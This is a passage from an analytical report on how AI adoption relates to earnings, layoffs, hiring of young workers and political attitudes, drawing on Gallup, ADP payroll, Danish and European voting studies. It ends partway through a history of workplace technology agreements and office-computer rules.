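Among the support agents, stronger workers did not pull ahead by using AI more. At Alibaba, the weakest fifth used the assistant in about 39 percent of their chats, compared with 18 percent for the strongest fifth. In the American study, weak and strong agents followed suggestions at similar rates, and because the strongest gained nothing from the tool, differences in use could hardly have put them further ahead. Uneven use is more likely to widen the gap with general tools that also help strong workers, as GPT-4 helped the better consultants.

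Take-up across the American workforce looks more like the bottom of the table. The highest-paid employees in Makridis's panel were about 2.4 times as likely to use AI frequently as the lowest-paid. If the higher-paid employees also produced more, low-paid users would need percentage gains about 2.4 times as large to keep the relative gap in output from growing. This is only a rough guide, because these people do different jobs and pay is an imperfect measure of skill. But even within the same occupations in Denmark, ChatGPT users had earned slightly more than non-users before the tool existed.

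Higher output may not bring higher pay. Whitney Zhang told MIT News that the right policy could differ greatly depending on whether AI raises the pay of lower-paid workers or high earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's earnings. Under that system, a beginner who resolves a third more issues per hour should earn more, unless the company raises the targets in response.

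## Whether slow adopters are the ones who lose work

Workers who are slow to take up AI could lose their jobs as well as miss out on a bonus. In one large American survey, people who had been laid off had used AI less at work than people who still had jobs, which seems to show this happening. But American payroll data show the clearest employment shortfall among workers in their early twenties, and younger workers adopt AI faster than older ones. Danish researchers who linked AI use to official pay records found almost no effect on earnings by the end of 2024.

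### Layoffs and AI use

In February 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 American workers, including 660 who were unemployed because of a layoff. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* compares how often the laid-off workers and the rest used AI in their jobs. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* adds the figures for occasional users.

| Use of AI at work | Laid-off workers | Employed workers |
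|---|---|---|
| Once a year or less | 62% | 50% |
| A few times a month or a year | 16% | 22% |
| At least a few times a week | 22% | 28% |

The gap persisted when Gallup adjusted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Adjusting for time matters because AI spread quickly, so someone who lost a job in early 2025 had less chance to use AI in that job than someone laid off later.

The gap was much wider in technology. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, Gallup's model predicted an 18 percent chance of layoff for tech workers who used AI less than once a month and 6 percent for other tech workers. But only 13 percent of the laid-off group, fewer than 100 people, had worked in technology. Across all industries, *AI literacy emerges as new fault line in tech layoffs* puts the chance of layoff at 5 percent for non-users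 and 3 percent for users, so the great majority of people who never used AI still had a job.

These percentages do not quite measure how often people lose jobs, because Gallup counted people who were out of work when it called. Someone who lost a job in 2025 and had already found another counted as employed. Suppose AI users and non-users lose their jobs equally often, but users take three months to find a new one and non-users take five. At any moment, five laid-off non-users would be out of work for every three laid-off users, the same ratio as Gallup's. In that case, using AI would help people get rehired without protecting them from layoffs. That is plausible, since some employers now screen applicants for AI skills.

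Non-users may also differ from users in ways that Gallup did not adjust for. A technology company's recruiters and office managers probably use AI less than its programmers do. If the company stops hiring and lets its recruiters go, they will look like slow adopters. James and Pendell acknowledge that the gap could reflect skills, types of role or other things the survey did not measure.

Planned job cuts can also be the reason workers don't use AI. An employer that plans to close a department has no reason to buy AI licenses for it, and a worker who expects to be laid off has little reason to learn a new tool.

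Slow adoption may still cause some of the gap. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, told reporters that frequent users may get more done, or employers may be tracking how often people use AI, for example by counting prompts. Harter thinks such monitoring is a mistake, because workers could protect themselves by prompting more than they need to.

Only about 1 percent of the laid-off workers, or roughly seven people, named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs. Companies, by contrast, blamed AI for about 40 percent of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Neither account is reliable. Workers may hear only that the company is restructuring, and Brookings pointed out in a 2026 review that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to hiring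 too many people after the pandemic.

The official reason for a layoff affects slow adopters less than how the employer chooses whom to cut. A company cutting costs for reasons unrelated to AI may still keep the people who use AI well, and one that replaces a whole team with AI will dismiss the team's fast adopters too.

Gallup's panel already records how often employees use AI, so Gallup could follow the same people over time and check whether those who rarely used it in 2024 were more likely to lose their jobs by 2026 than more frequent users in the same occupation.

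### Fewer jobs for the youngest workers

Layoffs are only one way to lose work, and most of the change in AI-exposed occupations seems to come from hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample is the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their AI exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

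Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

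The shortfall among young workers comes from hiring, not from more dismissals. A gap in hiring between exposed and other occupations opened after 2022. Over the same period, workers of all ages became less likely to leave their firms, voluntarily or not, and for the youngest the drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. Office computers, by contrast, mainly hurt older people who already had jobs, many of whom retired early.

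Slow adoption therefore probably doesn't explain the young workers' losses. A 23-year-old who has used ChatGPT since her first year of college is probably better prepared to work with AI than most of the people interviewing her, but that doesn't help if the firm has stopped hiring juniors. She also wouldn't appear in Gallup's layoff figures, because she was never hired. Only 6 percent of the unemployed adults Gallup asked said they were out of work because of a layoff.

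Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, which is much of what a new graduate offers, but makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable. Some evidence for this comes from records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to assist their own work, the youngest workers saw no such decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better. If the explanation is right, experience protects workers more than early adoption does, at least until the firms that hire fewer juniors run short of experienced people.

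The payroll records don't show who uses AI, so the young workers who use it best may still be the ones getting the remaining jobs. If so, slow adopters would be at a disadvantage within a group that is losing jobs anyway.

### How much of the shortfall AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. They tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows the percentage-point change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms in ADP's records since 2018.

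| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | +1.4 |

Adjusting for education halves the shortfall, and making all three adjustments together leaves an estimate for young workers that is no longer statistically different from zero. Whether to adjust for education depends on what caused the shortfall. Young graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, making employers reluctant to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

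Exposed occupations were also already declining before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in them rose sharply during the pandemic, gaining 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points relative to those occupations. The pandemic gain was gone by around November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, so a return to pre-pandemic levels cannot explain all of it.

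The shortfall is also much smaller in national surveys. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, and not clearly different from zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll data. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. But in professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. The shortfall may therefore be real in these mostly office-based industries, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy would be a mistake. ADP supplied the data and helps fund the Stanford lab behind the study, though it could review the paper only to protect confidential information.

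Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. The Brookings review describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which they think fits rising interest rates better than AI. The review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature, although it considers only the 2025 version of the payroll study. Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates did not change the results in the table, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that their measure of it comes from earlier decades and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what the 2022 increases did to office jobs.

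### Danish workers who used AI and those who did not

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares the pay of AI users with that of similar non-users over time, which none of the evidence above does. It uses a second Danish survey, which covered 25,000 workers in the same 11 exposed occupations in late 2024. This time the linked official records of pay, hours and occupation run through December 2024.

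AI users earned more than similar workers who neither used AI nor had employers who encouraged it. The gap was about 9 percent for users whose employers encouraged them and 4 percent for other users, but it was just as large before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard found that pay changed equally for users and non-users after November 2022, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used AI every day, those who had started by 2023 and those who said it saved them more than an hour a day.

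Krueger found in the 1990s that people who used computers at work earned more, but DiNardo and Pischke later objected that computer users might have been better paid anyway. Gallup's layoff figures may have the same problem. If the people who pick up AI first are the ones employers already valued, they would be less likely to lose their jobs even if AI did nothing for them.

The Danish comparison could miss some losses. Everyone who answered had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the sample excluded slow adopters who had already lost their jobs and left. Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this by comparing workplaces, using records that also follow people who had left. Workplaces that encouraged AI use hired and lost staff, including young staff, at about the same rate as those that did not. The data also end two years ago, when AI systems could do far less office work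 than they can now.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged AI use did not account for the decline. That counts against AI as the cause, unless employers hired less before adopting the tools because they expected to need fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that a comparison between workplaces would miss this. The American payroll study provides some evidence in the other direction. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. That comparison is cruder, because states with heavy AI use may also have more technology firms or differ in other ways.

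Danish AI users were, however, more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, with no sign of such a difference before it. Most of these moves were into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office clerk jobs, where people can often choose their own tools and do not need a license. The users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Some of them may have started using AI because they were new to their job. But if AI helped them move, slow adopters in Denmark missed job openings more than they lost jobs.

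### Missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published a report in November 2026 on jobs that employers never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites the report's estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but never got hired, which matches the payroll study.

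The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the benchmark period. In May 2026 the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, put it at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which used growth from 2015 to 2019 as the benchmark and a different group of industries. Growth over 2005 to 2019 was probably slower because those years include the 2008 financial crisis, so a benchmark that starts after the crisis makes the shortfall look larger.

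The cause is also uncertain. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing while their employment fell by 1.9 percent from its November 2022 peak. AI making workers more productive could explain this, but so could companies finding that they didn't need some of the people they had hired during the pandemic. The November report lists that hiring boom and higher interest rates as other possible causes. But it also finds that in the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021 in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

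We cannot tell from these job totals whether slow adopters are losing out, because the totals don't record who would have filled the jobs. A hiring freeze shuts out all applicants, however well they use AI.

### Who could cope with losing a job

Even if slow adopters are no more likely to lose their jobs, some of them would have much more trouble finding another. Manning and Aguirre combined four measures into an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which together employ 95.9 percent of American workers.

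| Part of the index | What it measures in each occupation | Evidence that it matters after a layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | The typical worker's net liquid wealth, meaning money they could spend quickly, minus debts | People with more savings can search longer and suffer less financial distress |
| Transferable skills | How similar the job's skills and activities are to those of other jobs, with growing jobs counting for more | People whose skills were 10 points more transferable lost 1 to 4 percent less in earnings |
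| Local openings | How far workers are concentrated in dense job markets | Swedes in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings |
| Age | The share of workers aged 55 or over | Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44 |

There is clearer evidence that savings help people get through unemployment than that they help people find a better job. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, people who received severance pay worth two months' earnings searched longer but did not earn noticeably more afterward.

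The adaptive capacity index has a correlation of 0.50 with AI exposure, so people in more exposed occupations tend to be better able to cope with losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 4.5 million fall in between.

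The 6.1 million figure comes from the January 9, 2026 version of the paper, and Manning and colleagues repeated it in a summary later that month. But Manning and Aguirre give 3.3 million out of 34.7 million highly exposed workers in an undated abstract on the web page for the NBER book that includes the paper. The analysis in that abstract covers only 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce, so the abstract is probably from an earlier draft, and 6.1 million is the figure to use.

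The change between the two versions also shows that the count is fragile. The vulnerable group grew by 2.8 million, while the whole highly exposed group grew by only 2.4 million. The extra occupations therefore can't explain all of the increase, and some occupations probably moved from the middle to the bottom of the ranking. A single big occupation near the cutoff could account for much of the change, since office clerks alone number 2.5 million. Manning and colleagues warn that results for individual occupations are sensitive to how they build the index, although the link between exposure and adaptive capacity held up under many alternatives.

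About 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers are women. Most are office clerks, secretaries, receptionists or medical secretaries, and they make up a larger share of workers in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Clerical workers also use AI much less than the content of their work would predict, so slow adoption and low adaptive capacity overlap most clearly in this group.

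In the payroll study, among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, the exposed ones shrank while the least exposed ones grew. The difference was visible among workers up to age 30, not just up to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that experience protects people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Many clerical workers don't have degrees.

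The index is less reliable for young workers, because its age component counts against workers only when they are 55 or older. An occupation full of 23-year-olds would score well on that component even if employers had stopped hiring beginners. Manning and Aguirre chose this measure because the evidence on older workers is stronger, but they point out that even a modest loss of pay early in a career can add up to a large loss over a lifetime.

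Moving to a growing occupation often requires more than learning to use AI. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (the range is 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. It calculates that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification. The Danes who switched occupations after taking up AI mostly moved into work that did not require one.

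## How exposure to automation and AI affects votes and attitudes

Most of the evidence that automation changes votes comes from studies of industrial robots, which spread through European factories from the 1990s. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) combined robot sales in 14 Western European countries with election results and the votes reported by about 100,000 people in the European Social Survey. It found that exposure to robots moved voters toward radical-right parties, such as the National Front in France and the Sweden Democrats. The research on AI is newer, and its results are mixed.

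### Robots and the radical right

The obvious way to measure a voter's exposure is to look up the person's job and ask how easily a machine could do it. Anelli and colleagues explain why that fails. A man who lost a well-paid factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would count as safe, and an unemployed man would have no score at all. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came:

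exposure = growth in the country's robots × the sum, over all occupations, of (chance of working in the occupation × threat to the occupation)

The chances come from labor surveys of the early 1990s and depend on a person's age, sex, education and region. The main measure of the threat is Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely computers are to take over each occupation. The alternative measure comes from a 1997 survey that asked workers whether new technology would reduce the number of jobs.

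In an invented example with three occupations, the threat scores are 0.9 for machine operators, 0.8 for clerks and 0.1 for teachers.

| Person | Chance of being a machine operator | Chance of being a clerk | Chance of being a teacher | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man without a degree | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Woman with a degree | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.46 |

If the country's stock of robots grew by 20 percent in the two years before an election, his exposure is 0.144 and hers is 0.092. The difference, 0.052, is about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in the real data. Anelli and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raises the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points if the threat scores come from the workers' survey.

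The researchers also compared electoral districts. An increase of one standard deviation in robot adoption raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 points; its average share was 5.7 percent. Firms buy more robots in good times, and good times could also affect votes, so the researchers used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the part of each country's growth in adoption that came from the technology itself.

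*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers 13 countries. Their university, Bocconi, reports that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose the radical right than voters at the 25th. Average support was around 5 percent, so the effect is large for parties of that size.

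The main weakness is that the score is built from age, sex and education. Men with little schooling may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and the main estimates do not adjust for these traits separately. Adjusting for social class, basic values and views on gay rights shrank the effect by about a quarter, though this may go too far, because losing out to automation may itself change people's values. Adjusting for lasting differences between regions changed the effect little. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

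Anelli and colleagues also looked at regions whose industries were investing heavily in computers and communications equipment, and found no significant change in how people there voted. So the political effects of robots may be a poor guide to the politics of office work, although regional figures could hide opposite shifts among secretaries and managers.

### Who protests and who stays home

Drawing on surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, Kurer argues that fear of losing status drives support for right-wing populists. In Gallego and Kurer's summary of the results, routine workers who kept their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for these parties, while those who became unemployed tended not to vote. Im and colleagues found a similar pattern across Western Europe. Working in an occupation at risk of automation was associated with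 right-wing populist voting among people just about managing on their income, but not among those already struggling.

Election results may contain little information about the people hurt most by automation. Suppose a town has 1,000 routine workers. A hundred lose their jobs and stop voting, and 5 percent of the other 900 switch to a protest party. The party gains 45 votes from people who are still employed, while the 100 who lost their jobs show up in the results only as slightly lower turnout.

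Exposure to robots also made people less satisfied with their government and less confident that they could influence politics. Someone who feels that way might vote for a party that promises to remove the current politicians, or might not vote at all. Gallego and Kurer say that researchers have done little research on what leads people to one or the other.

### Unions and welfare

Jane Gingrich found that workers in routine jobs were more likely than others to vote for the populist right, and also for the mainstream left. These workers were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with generous early retirement, more spending on public services or stronger job protection. If backlash came mainly from uncompensated losses, generous welfare states should see less of it. Gallego and Kurer describe her study as the only careful comparison of countries on this point.

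This finding is some evidence against the view that governments caused the backlash by failing to compensate the workers who lost out. It fits Kurer's view better, because an early pension does not restore a clerk's social standing. But it comes from one study, and countries with generous welfare states differ from others in many ways. Some may have expanded their welfare states because their workers were already discontented, which would hide any calming effect.

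Nobody seems to have tested the role of unions properly. Anelli and colleagues argue that unions used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, and that automation weakens this link by shrinking the workplaces where unions are strongest. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected the decline of unions partly explained why the reaction was right-wing. The team was still collecting union membership figures by industry and region to check.

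### What exposed workers ask for

Workers at risk of automation do not consistently want more help from the state. Some studies reviewed by Gallego and Kurer link this risk to support for redistribution, while others find no link. One survey in eight countries found that workers who thought a machine might take their job wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, but not on education or on programs that help people find work.

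There is better evidence that workers threatened by automation blame trade and immigration. Nicole Wu found that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and immigration, but held the same views as other workers on technology spending. In an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, people who heard about workers losing their jobs to technology became more supportive of trade barriers, which would not bring those jobs back. In another experiment, people who had to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. These reactions may explain why the mainstream left gained no support from exposure to robots in the European study, even though it has traditionally favored redistribution to reduce inequality.

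### Workers who gain

Workers who benefit from technology may also change how they vote. Gallego, Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers over time and found that those in industries that invested more in computers and communications got moderate, gradual pay rises. These workers also became more likely to vote for the party in government, particularly when the center-right was in power. An earlier version of the study found that the gains went to educated workers, who moved toward the Conservatives and away from Labour. Those who lost out leaned toward UKIP, which campaigned for Britain to leave the EU, but the data were too limited for firm conclusions about them.

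These ordinary winners don't permanently favor one party. If they reward whoever is in office when their pay rises, the political benefit shifts when the government changes.

A region can also move politically in the opposite direction from its workers who lose out to automation. Schöll and Kurer found that German regions with more robots or more investment in computers lost factory and routine jobs but gained a larger number in services and skilled office work. People in the growing occupations tend to hold more progressive views. A town could therefore move left overall while its former machinists move right, and a researcher who looked only at the town's election results would miss their backlash.

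### Exposure to AI

Workers exposed to AI in Western Europe seem to vote more like people who benefit from technological change. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranjit Lall of Oxford University combined survey data with an experiment. People in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, left-wing parties and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that this is because exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid without putting their jobs at much greater risk, so they see less need for a safety net.

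British workers do not entirely fit this account. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 percent of British workers expected to gain from AI at work and 24 percent expected to lose. The two groups differed on immigration and on investment in education and training, but they supported redistribution to a similar degree. If expecting to gain turned people against redistribution, the first group should have supported it less. Exposed workers may instead oppose redistribution because many of them are already well paid.

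In the United States, demand for AI skills seems to have helped the Democrats. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) used millions of online job ads to track the share of jobs in each county that asked for AI skills. They calculated the change in that share for each occupation, giving more weight to occupations that employed more of the county's workers in 2009. They compared this change with the shift in the county's vote between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

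A one-standard-deviation increase in demand for AI skills, or about 0.1 percent in the share of vacancies, was associated with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher. The difference was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. Voters in places where AI brought jobs, mostly moderates, rewarded the Democrats, who then held the White House. AI jobs also attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

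Such a small change in the mix of job ads is unlikely to have created enough jobs to win over three voters in every hundred. AI ads may instead be a sign of counties whose economies and populations were already changing in ways that favored Democrats. Antoniades and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and other local conditions, and the result held up. The 3.4 points is also a difference between counties in an election that the Democrats lost, so some counties with strong demand for AI skills may have moved toward the Republicans, only less than others did.

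The measure also captures where employers want people who can work with AI. It is a much weaker measure of where AI is replacing people, so it unsurprisingly identifies the workers who benefit.

Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, come closer to measuring where AI might replace workers. Their scores use Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude, and give tasks that Claude does mostly by itself twice the weight of tasks that people do with it. Of the 100 most exposed American counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, including those that contain Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle. Those 62 counties hold three-quarters of the 100 counties' population.

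Muro and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Big cities have many office jobs and many Democrats, and the data don't measure how exposed workers voted. States also don't differ much in exposure, with scores ranging from about 10 to 17 percent. Still, they think Democratic areas could become centers of anxiety about AI. If so, the geography would be very different from that of the robot era, when anger was strongest in factory regions and increased support for the radical right.

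### What people believe about AI and jobs

Most of the public is more pessimistic about AI than the workers Lall describes. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About 66 percent of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Only 24 percent knew that chatbots work by prediction.

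Participants outside the control group first read a made-up political statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised by 6.7 percentage points the share who wanted politicians to step in, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Everyone could also choose from three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 45 percent said they were willing to sign one, and reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced that share by about 3 points. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed.

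The difference between 45 and 3 percent suggests that surveys greatly overstate how many people will act on their worries about AI. Battiston and colleagues point out that even 3 percent would be 6.8 million signatures in the US, but that assumes everybody would get the same invitation and link, which rarely happens outside a survey.

Fear of AI may also put people off politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less likely to get involved in political questions about technology. The survey took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), well before ChatGPT, so the respondents were probably thinking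 of other kinds of AI.

To test whether believing that AI replaces jobs causes distrust in democracy, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Some read that AI would replace human labor and others that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI. Some of the difference may come from the job-creation message raising trust rather than the replacement message lowering it. The experiments measured reactions right after people read the message, and these reactions may fade within days.

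People who expect AI to replace workers want governments to restrain it. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a survey in which 37.5 percent of respondents thought AI replaces workers and does economic harm, while 33.5 percent thought it complements workers' skills. The first group favored taxing and regulating AI and also restricting immigration, while the second preferred policies that help workers adapt.

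Trying AI seems to make people less worried about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They gave participants three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT. The encouraged group felt no more at risk than the others of losing their jobs to technology or to someone better at using it. Its members thought better of AI and were less keen on limiting it, but they also supported social programs more and placed themselves further to the left.

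Haslberger and colleagues think users saw AI as good for themselves but disruptive for other people, and wanted the government to help those people. This seems to conflict with Lall's finding that exposed workers leaned away from the left. But working in an exposed occupation goes with years of better pay, whereas Haslberger and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of about half an hour with a chatbot. Their participants were also early adopters, and someone who had avoided ChatGPT until an employer insisted on it might react quite differently.

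### AI in the 2026 midterms

Battiston and colleagues set out to explain why parties said so little about AI. That had changed in the United States by the November 2026 elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

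AI probably did not cause that result. Transformer, an AI policy publication, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. The safety groups may have backed candidates who would have won anyway in a good year for Democrats, so their record is weak evidence of what voters wanted.

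The campaign themes also suggest that people can resent AI without falling behind at work. A retired teacher whose electricity bill has gone up, or a parent worried about a chatbot, can vote against AI companies even if AI hasn't affected their work. If these complaints spread faster than job losses, AI could become unpopular even among workers who use it every day.

The midterms also do not show whether an AI boom helps the party in power. Antoniades and colleagues studied only presidential elections, because moderates, the voters who responded to the economy, vote less in other races. The president was a Republican in 2026, so in places where AI brought jobs, moderates might have rewarded the Republicans while newly arrived graduates voted Democratic. Comparing counties between 2022 and 2026 could begin to separate the two effects, since the party in the White House changed but graduates'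 voting habits probably did not.

### Whether slowness itself matters

None of these studies measures how quickly a person adapts. Two payroll clerks could have the same age, sex, education and town, yet one may have used AI every day since 2023 while the other has never tried it. Anelli and colleagues' method would give them the same exposure score, as would Lall's, because they have the same occupation. The American studies would treat them alike because they live in the same county. Surveys about fear could tell them apart only if they held different beliefs, and a slow adopter may be calm about AI.

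The experiment by Haslberger and colleagues comes closest to testing whether slow adopters turn against AI, because it changed whether people used the technology. But it could not compare early adopters with late ones, and it did not test whether people who fall behind their colleagues become resentful. The claim about slow adopters is therefore untested, although there is fairly good evidence that people who lose out from automation turn against governments.

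A poll comparing the votes of AI users and non-users would not show whether using AI changes how people vote, because politics may affect who uses AI. Muro and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis showing that Democrats are more likely than other Americans to use AI and to work in exposed jobs. Many non-users told Gallup that they had ethical objections to AI. Some people are slow to adopt AI because they already dislike it, and a poll would make it look as though their slowness had caused the dislike.

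A better survey would follow the same people through at least two elections. The first round would record their votes, their trust in government, their views on AI, when they started using it and how often they use it. It would ask non-users whether their employer forbids AI, they see no use for it or they object to it. A short work task done with an AI system would measure proficiency directly, since people judge their own gains badly. The survey would also need to keep interviewing people who leave their jobs, or it would lose those with the most reason to be angry.

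Researchers could then compare colleagues in the same occupation who had voted the same way before. If slow adoption causes backlash, slow adopters should move toward protest parties, or stop voting, even while they still have jobs. If only job loss matters, slow and fast adopters should vote alike until some of them are laid off. If dislike of AI comes before slow adoption, the two groups should already differ in the first round. Asking about status would also help, because Kurer's argument implies that a clerk who now takes instructions from a younger colleague may react even if her pay hasn't changed.

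The survey would need roughly 2,900 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 23 percent in support for a party. Studying people who have lost their jobs is harder, since even Gallup's large layoff survey included only 660 of them. Denmark may be the best place to start because Humlum and Vestergaard's survey there already links AI use to official records. The main addition would be questions about politics, asked again after the next election.

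## How worker pressure becomes laws, contracts and refusals

Workers who dislike a technology can act without waiting for an election, by bargaining over it, lobbying for a law or refusing to use it. When computers reached offices, the people who pressed hardest for rules were mostly those who sat at a screen all day, and slow adopters played little part. The AI rules that workers have won since 2023 also come mainly from organized workers whom AI threatens to replace or monitor, with some help from public fear of job losses.

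### Rules for office computers

In the 1970s, Norwegian unions and employers began signing technology agreements, which set conditions for bringing computers into a workplace. Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist who had advised the metalworkers' union, described such agreements to a New Zealand audience in 1980. According to a newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, employees had the right to retraining, to information about new systems and to a part in developing them. Norwegian workers could also elect shop stewards to deal with computers. These terms limited how an employer introduced a system, but they did not let workers block one.

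Agreements like these depended on strong unions. British unions wanted them too, but few managed to influence how employers introduced new technology. In the same newspaper report, an official of New Zealand's insurance workers' union said the country had few such agreements.

San Francisco office workers complained that video display terminals, the screens and keyboards of the time, gave them eyestrain and stiff necks, and some feared that the screens caused miscarriages. The Service Employees International Union helped draft a city ordinance, which passed in December 1990. Time reported that it covered some 56,000 workers. The ordinance required firms with 15 or more workers to supply adjustable chairs, wrist rests and antiglare shields, and it let anyone who worked at a screen for four hours or more take a 15-minute break every two hours.

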